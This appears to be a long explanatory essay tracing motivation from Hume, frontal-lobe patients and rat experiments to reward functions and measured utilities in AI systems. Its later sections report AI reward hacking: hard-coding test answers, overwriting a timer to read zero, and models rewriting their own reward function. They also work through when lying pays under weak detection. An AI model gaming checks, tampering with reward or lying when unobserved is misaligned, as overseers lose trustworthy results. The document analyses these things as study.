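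In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose that goals help to create our categories. If you only want to walk to the park, all the routes there count as the same, but if you also want coffee, you start to divide them into those that pass the café and those that don't. This challenges another part of Byrnes's account, in which the cortex learns ideas mainly by predicting what it will sense, and the steering subsystem then makes some of them matter.

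This is plausible, and it would mean that the ideas available to an assessor might differ depending on whether it was trained on a hungry animal or a frightened one. But Amir and colleagues define a goal as an order of preference among kinds of experience, and don't try to explain where the order comes from. In their example, a rat prefers paths to food when it is hungry and paths to water when it is thirsty, so the order again depends on signals from the hypothalamus.

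Juechems and Summerfield couldn't explain why their student chose law over medicine. On Byrnes's account, she imagines each career, and her assessors forecast how she would react to a courtroom, a hospital ward or her parents' pride. Gershman would add that she may favour the career in which she expects to do better than she now thinks she can. Her inborn reactions did not need to include any about law, but without them or some other source of preference, she would have no reason to choose either career.

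## What reasoning and motivation each contribute to a decision

The student choosing between law and medicine can learn facts by thinking, such as how long the training for each career takes and what lawyers and doctors earn. Thinking may not be able to make her want either career. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Studies of people with damaged frontal lobes, and of rats whose hunger changes, offer some evidence on whether he was right.

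### Hume's argument

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By passions he meant desires and emotions. Philosophers now call his view the Humean theory of motivation, and its main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasoning changes only what a person believes, for example about what is true or what causes what.
2. A person acts only if she has a goal, and no belief supplies a goal by itself.
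3. So reasoning moves a person to act only if she already has a desire that her new belief can serve.

Someone might accept the second premise because people with the same beliefs can act differently. For example, two people might both believe that it will rain and that an umbrella would keep them dry, but only one takes an umbrella. The other leaves hers at home because she likes walking in the rain. They agree about the facts, so they must differ in what they want. Similarly, Robinson and Berridge's rats suddenly approached the salt lever when their need for sodium changed, although they had learned nothing new about the lever.

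Reasoning often creates and removes desires. Someone with toothache who learns that a dentist can cure it will want an appointment, and someone about to eat a mushroom will stop wanting it if she learns that it is poisonous. Hume accepted cases like these, because the reasoning only redirects a desire the person already had, to be free of pain or to stay alive. In 2009, the philosopher Neil Sinhababu stated this as the rule that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its premises.

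Thomas Nagel described a harder case in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Suppose a woman who isn't thirsty realises that she will be thirsty on tomorrow's walk, so she buys water. Nagel would say that she wants the water because she sees that tomorrow's thirst gives her a reason to act today. A Humean can answer that she already had a general wish to be comfortable in the future. But if her buying the water is the only evidence for that wish, the Humean theory can never be shown to be wrong. To test it, we need a way to identify a desire without relying on the action it is supposed to explain.

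### Desire as the representation of a reward

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argues that to desire an outcome for its own sake is to represent it as a reward. The brain does this by using the representation to produce the signal that drives reward learning, which Schroeder identifies with dopamine. Desires usually move people to act, and satisfying them usually feels good, but he argues that neither of these makes something a desire.

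Suppose a father wants his daughter to pass an exam. When he hears that she has passed, his dopamine neurons fire, and the signal strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led up to the news. According to Schroeder, the father's desire is this connection between representing her success and the learning signal. He could have the same desire even if he were unable to help her or too depressed to enjoy the news.

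This explains how people can have desires they can't act on, such as hoping that a team won yesterday's match. It also means that Humeans could in principle find a desire in the brain before anyone acts. If they are right, the brain of the woman in Nagel's example should already treat her future comfort as a reward before she thinks about tomorrow.

The dopamine evidence makes Schroeder's account harder to apply than it seemed in 2004. Costa and colleagues found dopamine responses to neutral sounds in rats, and Greenstreet and colleagues found dopamine responses in mice to the animals' own turns. The animals don't seem to have desired the sounds or the turns, so Schroeder needs to limit his theory to the dopamine that carries reward errors. Critics also object that a person who lost all ability to learn from reward might still want a drink of water. If so, representing something as a reward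 may be the normal way people acquire a desire rather than the desire itself.

### Patients who know better

If wanting and reasoning are separate, brain damage might impair one and spare the other. The best-known possible examples involve damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower inner part of the frontal lobes, which overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man they called EVR, who had lost much of this region when surgeons removed a tumour. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he went bankrupt in a business venture and divorced twice. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours. He compared menus and seating plans, drove to each place to see how busy it was, and still couldn't decide.

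The review *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* describes the same pattern in other patients, who keep average intelligence and memory but make choices that harm their long-term interests. In 2003 the philosopher Adina Roskies argued that such patients can judge what is morally right without feeling moved to do it. If she is correct, a moral judgement does not by itself motivate a person to act, much as Hume thought.

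Damasio explains these failures with the somatic marker hypothesis. A somatic marker is a bodily feeling that a person has learned to associate with an outcome. Someone who once lost money by lending it to a charming friend might feel dread when a charming colleague asks for a loan, and the dread makes her wary before she has worked out the odds. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, compare a negative marker to an alarm bell. The feeling can come from a fresh bodily reaction, but according to the survey *Unconscious knowledge*, the brain more often bypasses the body through what Damasio calls the "as-if body loop".

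### The Iowa gambling task

Damasio's group at the University of Iowa devised a card game to measure these problems. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, choosing each one from any of four decks. Every card wins money, but some also lose it:

| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in the first ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, of $150 to $350 | −$250 |
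| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $50 each | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

Players don't know any of this, or how long the game will last. In a 1997 experiment, the Iowa group tested ten healthy people and six patients with ventromedial damage. The researchers stopped the game at intervals to ask what the players knew, and measured how much the players sweated in the five seconds before each choice.

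At about the 50th card, healthy players began to have a hunch about which decks were good, and at about the 80th they could explain the game. But they had already started to sweat more before choosing from the bad decks, and to choose the good ones more often. The patients did not sweat more before bad choices, and they kept choosing the bad decks. Three of them worked out which decks were bad and still chose them. The Iowa group concluded that knowledge is not enough for good decisions, and that emotional signals can guide people before they have that knowledge.

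### What players know, and what the damage impairs

The claim that feelings come before knowledge did not hold up well. The Iowa group had asked players only to say what they knew and felt about the game, and people often leave things out when they answer broad questions. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, asked 20 students much more specific questions after the first 20 cards and then after every ten. The students rated each deck and estimated its wins, how often it lost and how much. From these answers, Maia and McClelland calculated

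expected result per card = win − (losses in ten cards / 10) × average loss

A student who thought that deck B paid $100 per card but lost $1,250 on one card in ten would expect to lose $25 per card (100 − 0.1 × 1,250 = −25). At every stage, most students could identify a deck that had given them good results so far, and they reported this knowledge more reliably than they acted on it. Nearly all the students who chose well could give figures that justified their choice. One exception seemed to be choosing at random, and another gave a sensible reason in words.

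So an unconscious feeling isn't needed to explain good choices in the game. Maia and McClelland accept that their results don't rule one out, since a person can have conscious knowledge without using it to choose.

Bechara and colleagues reply that their main claim was that an emotional signal, conscious or not, has to connect what people know with what they do. They say the hypothesis was never mainly about unconscious knowledge. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* similarly notes that critics seem to assume somatic markers must be unconscious or replace reasoning. This defence is fair, and the patients who knew which decks were bad are better evidence for the hypothesis than the early sweating was.

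The sweating is also hard to interpret. In the original game, the bad decks have both the worst and the most variable results. Maia and McClelland describe a version by Ingrid Tomb and colleagues in which the good decks varied most. Players preferred the good decks but still sweated more before choosing them. The Iowa group suggested that this sweating reflected a positive marker. But if sweating can mean either "avoid" or "approach", the player needs some other signal to know which it means.

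There may also be a simpler explanation for the patients' choices: they may have trouble dropping a choice that used to pay. Deck B pays $100 a card until its first loss, at about the ninth card, so it looks excellent at first. In 2003 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found that people with ventromedial damage learned a simple rule normally but had trouble when it reversed. In a later study, they reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, and the patients played about as well as healthy people.

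Bechara and colleagues answer that people need a "stop" signal to abandon an old choice, and that this signal is a somatic marker. But if every signal that stops a response counts as emotional, it is hard to see what result could refute the hypothesis. Their stronger reply is that some patients pass simple reversal tests and still fail the card game. Patients also leave a bad deck after a loss, as healthy players do, but return to it sooner.

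Healthy players also return to deck B. In *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022) counted the cards that Maia and McClelland's students took from each deck. The students who answered the detailed questions took about 22 cards from deck B but only 14 or 15 from deck A, although the two decks lose the same amount overall. A second group, who got the original broad questions, took 27 from deck B. Chiu and colleagues conclude that players are short-sighted and care more about how often they lose than about how much. That seems too harsh, because the two groups took about 64 and 59 of their 100 cards from the good decks, and a player has to try deck B several times to discover that it loses money overall. Still, the gap between knowing and choosing evidently occurs in healthy people as well as in brain-damaged patients.

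The task also doesn't isolate emotion, because people with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes, do badly too. Bechara and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to problems with working memory, the ability to keep information in mind briefly. Ventromedial damage also affects more than emotion, since the region overlaps with the one where Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found neurons whose activity tracks the value of juices. A patient might choose badly because he can no longer compare what the options are worth, and his flat emotions could be another effect of the same damage.

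### Whether emotion is a value function

In his interview with Patel, Sutskever recalled a patient much like EVR, a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. When asked what corresponds to emotion in machine learning, Sutskever said it should be "some kind of a value function thing".

A value function estimates future reward, so a learner can tell how well it is doing before it knows the final result. Sutskever gave the example of a chess player who loses a piece and knows at once that she has made a mistake. Without a value function, she would have to finish the game before learning anything from it.

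The idea explains quite well why EVR spent his evenings comparing restaurants. Suppose one restaurant would give him 10 units of future reward and another 10.1, and each further minute of comparison reduces the total by 0.2. Even if another minute were certain to identify the better restaurant, he would gain at most 0.1 from it, so he should pick either one and go. But a man with no sense of what the meal or his time is worth has no reason to stop comparing.

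The gambling task fits less well, because the patients could make up their minds but preferred the wrong decks. When Julie Stout and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to patients' choices, those choices seemed to depend more on the latest outcome than on a deck's whole history. Nine of deck B's first ten cards win $100 without a loss, so someone who considers only the latest card will usually think it an excellent deck. Such a patient still has a value function, but it mostly reflects recent outcomes.

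It is also doubtful that these patients lose all emotion. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, reasonably questions whether the man in Sutskever's story lost his emotions completely, and whether the damage affected his thinking as well. Bechara and colleagues reported that the patients in the card game still sweated after wins and losses, but not before a choice. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio wrote that a patient he called Elliot hardly ever showed emotion, but occasionally had a brief outburst of anger.

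Even in healthy people, emotions do more than a value function. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (Rolls, 2025) defines emotions as states that occur when someone gets, misses or loses a reward or a punishment, or encounters a sign of one. The pleasure of seeing food is close to a value, since it reflects expected reward. But frustration at missing an expected reward is more like a negative prediction error, and relief when expected pain does not come is more like a positive one. Rolls also thinks there may be about 100 inborn rewards and punishments, each with its own kind of feeling. A value function would reduce all of these to one number and lose the differences between them.

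Later in the interview, Sutskever suggested more cautiously that evolution has fixed how emotions modulate a person's value function, and that emotions work in so many situations because they are simple. The Forum commentary objects that emotions are complex, since shame, for example, is hard to tell from guilt. But simple inborn reactions could produce complex feelings if people learn what to react to, as Byrnes's trained predictors would allow. The evidence is compatible with this weaker version of Sutskever's idea, though EVR's case can't show whether emotions are simple.

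Sutskever also said that a value function only speeds up learning, and that anything it makes possible can be done more slowly without one. That claim is about training, whereas EVR had decades to learn which restaurants he liked but had trouble using what he knew.

### Knowing what an action brings

Rats can also fail to act on what they know, even with healthy brains. To find out whether a rat is pursuing a goal, psychologists train it to press a lever for food and then make that food nauseating. Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo (2014), in *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, explain that a rat pursuing a goal will stop pressing, because it knows what the lever produces and no longer wants it. But after long training, rats may keep pressing out of habit. These rats act without wanting the result, so Hume's second premise does not cover habits.

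Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson found that a change in need may not affect how much an animal works for a reward until the animal has experienced the reward in that state. In experiments that Balleine published in 1992, rats that weren't hungry learned to press a lever for a new food. He then made them hungry and let them press the lever without giving them any food, so that they could not learn anything new about it during the test. The hungry rats pressed no more than rats that weren't hungry, unless they had previously eaten that food while hungry. Likewise, rats trained while hungry kept pressing when they were full, unless they had previously eaten the food while full.

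Balleine and Dickinson call this incentive learning. The rat knows that the lever brings food, and its body needs food, but it doesn't infer that the food is now worth more. It seems to store how much the food was worth the last time it ate some in a given state. Suppose the food was worth 1 to the rat when it was full and would be worth 7 now that it is hungry. The rat keeps pressing as if the food were worth 1 until it eats some while hungry.

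This is a problem for the version of the homeostatic model that best explained the salt experiment. A hungry rat that worked out how much the food would reduce its present drive would press harder immediately. Yet Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the salt lever without first tasting salt in their new condition. The difference may be that the salt lever was only a signal, and the rats did not have to press it to get salt. According to Balleine and Dickinson, a bodily need can directly change how attractive a signal is, while an action performed for its outcome depends on what the animal has learned the outcome is worth.

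Balleine and Dickinson suggested that an animal learns how much to want a food from how good it tastes when the animal is hungry. But in 2009 Kate Wassum, Balleine and colleagues showed that hunger's effect on taste could be separated from its effect on how hard rats work for food. When they blocked opioid receptors in the nucleus accumbens, hunger no longer made sugar taste better, judging by the rats' licking, but the rats still worked harder for it. When they blocked the receptors in part of the amygdala instead, hunger still made the sugar taste better but no longer made the rats work harder. So tasting the food matters, but the rat may not learn how much to want it from the extra pleasure in the taste. Berridge's distinction between "liking" and "wanting" fits this result better than Balleine and Dickinson's suggestion does.

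Incentive learning matters for Hume's argument because it shows that a need and a relevant belief may not be enough to produce a desire. The rat must also have some experience that connects them. In people, being told something can partly replace that experience. Someone can be told, for example, that cold water is wonderful after a long run, though a person who has never run far may not find this very motivating.

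### Separate circuits for goals and plans

If knowing what the lever does and wanting the food are separate, different parts of the brain may handle them. Bruno Averbeck and Elisabeth Murray propose this for primates in *Hypothalamic Interactions with Large-Scale Neural Circuits Underlying Reinforcement Learning and Motivated Behavior* (2020). They describe a ventral circuit, which includes the amygdala, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, and a dorsal circuit, which includes the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, part of the parietal cortex and the dorsal striatum. Because the ventral circuit has many connections with the hypothalamus and the dorsal circuit has very few, they propose that the ventral circuit sets goals and the dorsal circuit organises the behaviour that achieves them.

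For a thirsty monkey, the ventral circuit would make water the goal, and the dorsal circuit would work out which branch to climb along to reach it. The proposal would explain why the card game is hard for both groups of patients. A person with ventral damage might know which decks are bad but not want to avoid them, while one with dorsal damage might want to win but lose track of the decks. Both would take too many bad cards, so it's impossible to identify which problem a patient has from the score alone.

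The wiring shows where signals about bodily needs can easily go, but not what each circuit does with them. The dorsal circuit could also help set goals that don't depend much on bodily needs. For example, if an experimenter tells someone to press a button whenever a red light appears, pressing it becomes her goal even though red lights have no bearing on the bodily needs her hypothalamus monitors. Averbeck and Murray can reply that she follows the instruction because she wants the payment or the experimenter's approval.

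### Choosing a goal and pursuing it

Randall O'Reilly divides a goal into three parts in *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation* (2020). The orbitofrontal cortex tracks the outcome, such as food or company, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex tracks the plan. The anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, weighs the benefits of the outcome against the effort and other drawbacks of the plan.

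These parts influence one another until they settle on a combination that fits. In one of O'Reilly's computer models, a simulated rat called Emery has two needs at a time, such as water and vitamins, and can see meat, water, sugar and vegetables. The vegetables might be bitter and the meat rotten. Emery's simulated brain areas adjust to each other until they settle on one target, which the model holds while Emery approaches it. Each bit of progress produces a burst of simulated dopamine. O'Reilly thinks that the brain considers one plan at a time. The basal ganglia, a group of deep regions that includes the striatum, either approve the plan or reject it. If they reject it, the brain considers another.

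O'Reilly also thinks that people value things differently when choosing a goal than when pursuing one. While choosing, they are cautious because they know they may get stuck with their choice. Once they have started, they want to finish, and giving up is unpleasant. He uses this to explain procrastination. Suppose a writer expects an overdue paper to bring a benefit of 5 but take 6 units of effort, for a total of −1, while answering an easy email scores +1. She answers the email. A deadline that adds a penalty of 3 for not writing makes the paper the better choice. Once she is writing, each finished page gives her a sense of progress, and she wonders why she put it off.

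O'Reilly says that this contrast clearly demonstrates two value functions, but a simpler explanation requires only one. The writer may have overestimated how unpleasant the work would be and corrected the estimate once she began. This doesn't easily explain why some people make the same mistake every month, since a good learner should correct it. O'Reilly also cites studies by Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer, who found that people think differently before and after they commit to a goal, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they value things differently.

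O'Reilly describes a pursuit phase in which people hold on to an abstract goal for hours. Richman and colleagues' mice offer some support for this, because they showed a similar persistence, staying with food or water for many choices at a time, although they were only choosing between two spouts. If O'Reilly is right, a person's preference between the paper and the email depends partly on which one she has already started.

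### Goals that genes did not specify

O'Reilly holds that biological needs ultimately drive all goals, however abstract. Rolls gives reasoning more independence. In his theory, emotions help people learn how to get the rewards that genes specify, such as sweet tastes and pleasant touch, but the brain's reasoning systems can supply different goals from the emotional systems, as well as other ways of reaching the same goals.

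For example, a woman might decide not to have children so that she can become a surgeon. Her genes made sex rewarding, presumably because it led to children, but she uses contraception to have sex without getting pregnant. She may also give up sleep and company for years to pass her exams. Her plan depends on thinking about a distant future that brings no immediate sensory reward.

This doesn't contradict Hume, who never claimed that people want only what helps them to reproduce. The woman who trains as a surgeon may do it because she wants to save lives or be admired. Rolls's claim is about whether her goals serve the rewards her genes specified, while Hume's is about whether reasoning could have given her a goal without any earlier desire. Evolution might have given her a wish for admiration, and reasoning could then have led her to a career that left her without children.

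EVR could describe sensible plans but failed to carry them out, which suggests that reasoning needs help to keep a person pursuing a goal. But he still started businesses and got married, so the damage had not removed all his desires, and his failures can't show what reasoning could do without desire. A counterexample to Hume would be someone who adopts a goal because of an argument, even though the goal serves nothing she already wants. Under Schroeder's theory, her brain should not treat the goal, or anything it would bring her, as a reward before she hears the argument.

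## Artificial agents given an explicit reward or utility function

Hume thought that reasoning can't supply a goal without an earlier desire. An engineer can give an artificial agent a goal by writing a reward function, code that turns events into a number, and training the agent to collect as much reward as possible. This works for every goal only if every goal can be written as a reward. Even then, the agent may not end up pursuing what the engineer had in mind.

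### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when this is true. They treat a goal as an order of preference among histories (sequences of observations and actions) and gambles over histories.

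If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, a utility function fits them, and the reward for each event can simply be the change in utility that it brings. But that change may depend on everything that happened before, so calculating it could take a perfect memory. Engineers usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action. Bowling and colleagues' theorem therefore needs its fifth axiom, about timing, which gives utility the form

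*u*(event, then history) = *r*(event) + *γ*(event) × *u*(history)

where *r* is the reward and *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that can differ from event to event.

Under this formula, an early event can shrink the difference in value between two later histories but can't reverse it. Suppose delivering a parcel is worth 10 to a robot's designer and delivering a letter is worth 4. If a flat tyre comes first, with a reward of −3 and a *γ* of 0.5, the totals become 2 for the parcel and −1 for the letter, so the parcel is still better. If the designer preferred letters after a flat tyre and parcels otherwise, no Markov reward would match those preferences.

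Some sensible goals do reverse in this way. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between another 0 and another 1. Always choosing 1 gives the highest average total, 1.5, but the total varies between 1 and 2. A designer who cares enough about steady results wants the agent to choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that the total is always 1. The best choice then depends on the first result, which is not included in the information used to calculate a Markov reward. The designer can fix this by including it.

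### A task that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found a very small task with the same problem. An agent has the same two actions available in two situations and must take a different action in each. For example, a robot might pass through two rooms and have to switch on a red lamp in one and a blue lamp in the other, in either order.

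Let red and blue earn *a* and *b* in the first room, and *c* and *d* in the second:

| Lamps | Acceptable | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Red, then blue | Yes | *a* + *d* |
| Blue, then red | Yes | *b* + *c* |
| Red, then red | No | *a* + *c* |
| Blue, then blue | No | *b* + *d* |

The two acceptable totals add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable routes therefore can't each have a higher total than both unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer picks. If the acceptable routes tie for the highest total, all four routes tie. Discounting doesn't help, because it only rescales *c* and *d*.

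DeepMind (2021), the AI company where several of these researchers worked, gives a similar example of a robot that must go all the way round a grid, clockwise or anticlockwise.

Memory solves the lamp problem. If the situation in the second room includes the colour of the first lamp, the designer can give a reward of 1 for a different colour. This makes the limit less severe, but the designer has to know in advance which parts of the past matter.

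Abel and colleagues generated random tasks, each defined as a set of acceptable behaviours, in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no matching reward. Fewer tasks had a matching reward when the acceptable behaviours differed more from one another. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives general conditions for when a matching reward exists in three classes of task, including multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks.

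Abel and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that takes a description of a small environment and a list of acceptable behaviours, and either returns a reward function that makes exactly those behaviours optimal or reports that none exists. But they proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments and still have no single reward function that works in both. So a designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will act in may be unable to write a suitable reward function, even for a task that is easy to describe.

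### The objection from evolution

Hamidi and Deacon doubt that living things have the complete preferences that the reward hypothesis requires. Evolution has produced both grass and grasshoppers, and neither is better overall. They conclude that an organism's ultimate goal, to last long enough to reproduce, is a condition to meet rather than a quantity to maximise, so no reward can represent it.

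This doesn't seem to follow, because a grasshopper never has to choose between being a grasshopper and being grass. Evolution may not rank species, but a grasshopper can still rank the leaves in front of it, and an engineer can rank what a robot might do.

Their argument about limits on risk is more relevant to engineering. The mouse that must keep its average risk below 5 per cent may do best by choosing at random, visiting the rich patch half the time. Maximising a single reward never requires random choice, because some fixed rule always does at least as well. But an engineer doesn't have to use a single reward. She could give a self-driving taxi an explicit two-part objective, telling it to be as punctual as possible while keeping its average risk of a crash below a stated limit.

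### Objectives for acting and objectives for training

An engineer can put an objective into an agent in two ways. In one, a planner uses the objective to compare predicted outcomes every time it acts. Suppose a warehouse robot predicts that it can deliver three parcels through the left aisle but will break a vase, or deliver two parcels safely through the right aisle. Its utility function gives 2 for each parcel and −10 for a broken vase, so left scores −4, right scores 4, and the robot goes right. If the engineer changes the vase penalty to −1, left scores 5 and the robot goes left at its next decision.

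In the other arrangement, the objective only shapes a neural network during training. The network turns camera images into actions by means of a large number of adjustable weights. A policy-gradient method, one of the standard ways to train it, changes each weight by

learning rate × reward × (rate at which the weight raises the log probability of the action taken)

Suppose a robot has a single weight *w* and turns right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)). When *w* is 0, it turns right half the time. If the learning rate is 1 and the robot gets a reward of 1 for turning right, *w* rises to 0.5 and the probability rises to 62 per cent. After enough rewarded right turns, it nearly always turns right.

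The engineer can then delete the reward function without changing the robot's behavior. If vases stop mattering, the robot will still avoid them until someone retrains it. Robinson and Berridge's rats, by contrast, approached the salt lever without retraining.

Many systems combine search with learned evaluation. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, searches through possible moves and uses a network trained on earlier games to evaluate most of the positions it reaches.

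### Whether reward becomes the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against the common assumption that an agent trained on reward will want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward over completing its task when it can't do both. For example, a reward optimiser that was rewarded in training for eating pizza would give up the pizza to get the reward.

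Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If thoughts about pizza led the agent to eat pizza, training strengthens those thoughts, and the agent doesn't need to think about reward for this to happen. Similarly, people come to care about their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

In a note added in 2023, Turner limits his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, like the one that trained the robot to turn right. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, cites an objection by the writer known as Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is clearly right for a planner that searches for the action with the highest predicted reward. People plan too, so Turner's argument may not apply to a machine that works like a brain.

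Language models raise a problem for Turner's view that ordinary training is unlikely to produce agents that seek reward. Before reinforcement learning begins, they learn to predict an enormous amount of text, some of it about AI systems that seek reward. They may therefore already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Turner now accepts that this makes reward-seeking more likely than he believed in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

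Normal behaviour doesn't show whether a model is pursuing the task or the reward, because completing the task usually brings the reward. A model's written reasoning is also ambiguous, since "to get the reward" may just be a loose way to describe doing well. A test has to separate completing the task from getting the reward. In an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, models could rewrite their own reward function, but did so in far fewer than 1 per cent of trials. This supports Turner, but an agent can seek reward without tampering with the code that calculates it.

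The same question arises about people. In lecture slides, de Font Reaulx describes two opposing demands on whatever plays the role of reward in us. It has to be simple enough to come from inborn signals, but it should also be what a person is ultimately trying to achieve. Byrnes's theory mostly meets the first demand. A child's inborn flinch can train her to avoid a shed full of spiders without her ever making it a goal not to flinch.

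### Utilities measured in language models

A language model's choices might fit a utility function even though nobody writes one for it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 23 models, using 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which event it would prefer, telling it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options swapped and combined the answers.

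They then gave each outcome a mean utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², and adjusted these until the following formula matched the model's choices as well as possible:

probability of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ[(*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)]

Φ is the same cumulative normal curve that Ballesta and colleagues used for the monkeys' choices. If *x* has a mean of 2, *y* has a mean of 1 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives the model an 84 per cent chance of choosing *x*. Comparing every pair would take more than 120,000 questions, so the researchers focused on pairs whose utilities seemed close.

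The more capable a model was, as measured by its score on a test of general knowledge, the more accurately the formula predicted choices it had not been fitted to. The preferences of more capable models were also more consistent. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, with *x* preferred to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. For the largest models, the proportion was below 1 per cent.

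Other results suggest that the utilities are more than a ranking. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. The models also seemed to value some states for what they led to. If a good ending has a utility of 10 and a bad one 0, a state that leads to the good ending 70 per cent of the time should have a utility of 7. The larger models' utilities fit this pattern more closely, but only when the probabilities were realistic.

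A utility function that fits a model's choices well shows only that the model chooses as if it had that function. Mazeika and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict the utility of an outcome from a model's internal activity, and in larger models it did nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. Like the recordings from the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, this result shows that the activity carries information about utility, but not that this information determines the choice. One could test that, as in the stimulation experiments, by changing the activity and seeing whether the model's choices change as predicted.

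Choosing a letter is also very different from acting. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is well above chance if there are many paintings, but the utilities still leave many answers unexplained.

The study's most striking results are exchange rates between lives. GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, behaved as if one Japanese life were worth about ten American ones, although the researchers note that the same model may deny any such preference if someone asks it directly. They calculated the rates by fitting a curve to the utility of saving *N* lives in each country:

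*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

If *a* is 1 for both countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan, ten American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life, because ln(10) is about 2.3. If the gap in *b* were half as big, the ratio would be about three to one. A modest difference in how often a model picks one country over another can therefore produce a large ratio.

The forced choice may also create preferences that a model wouldn't otherwise show. Combining both orders keeps a habit of answering "A" from counting as a preference, but it makes a model that always answers "A" look indifferent. The utilities would be more convincing if they stayed the same when someone reworded the questions, asked which outcome was worse, or added the option of treating both countries equally. If GPT-4o nearly always chose equal treatment when it could, the ten-to-one rate would reflect the question more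 than the model's values. As with the third job candidate, adding an option can also change the ratio between the original two.

### Meeting an objective in the wrong way

A written objective can fail to capture what its author wanted. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this with the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. The genie granted the wish exactly as stated, and Midas lost his food and his daughter.

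One reason this happens is that a reward has to depend on something a computer can detect. Byrnes gives the example of lying in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. A penalty for lying, which seems like a good idea, is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, which seems like a bad one, because it applies only when someone catches the lie. Suppose an honest answer earns 5 points, a lie earns 8, and getting caught subtracts 20. If the designer catches one lie in ten, lying earns 6 on average, which is more than honesty earns. The penalty works only if she catches more than 15 per cent of lies.

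Designers may also reward the wrong thing because they mix up what they want with their beliefs about how to get it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine the two. For example, someone who wants clean plates might give a kitchen robot 1 point for each clean plate and 5 for running the dishwasher. The robot could then earn more by running an empty dishwasher all day than by cleaning plates.

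It is hard to stop such agents from exploiting loopholes in their specifications without losing what makes them useful. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that there is no principled difference between meeting a specification in a clever, unforeseen way and exploiting a loophole in it. An agent that searches widely enough to find clever solutions will also find loopholes.

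An agent's motive for exploiting a loophole can be hard to identify. For example, an agent that spends much of a security test studying how the scorer works might do so because it wants a high score, or because the scorer is a good guide to what the task requires.

Turner therefore distinguishes gaming a specification, such as hard-coding a test's expected answers, from seeking reward for its own sake. He thinks that AI systems have so far done almost entirely the former. A reader of his follow-up essay, *2025 era reward hacking*, replied with the case of an AI that was told to minimise a program's running time and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. The case is second-hand, but it shows that the two behaviours can be hard to tell apart. The AI changed the measurement itself, but it may have done so because it interpreted its instructions as calling for a reading of zero.

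### Byrnes's case for designing rewards

Byrnes thinks that AI researchers may eventually build machines that learn and plan as brains do, and that these machines will need a reward function just as brains need a steering subsystem. The reward function would be a tiny part of the code but would have an enormous effect. For example, AlphaZero becomes very good at winning a board game if it gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and very good at losing if an engineer swaps the two numbers.

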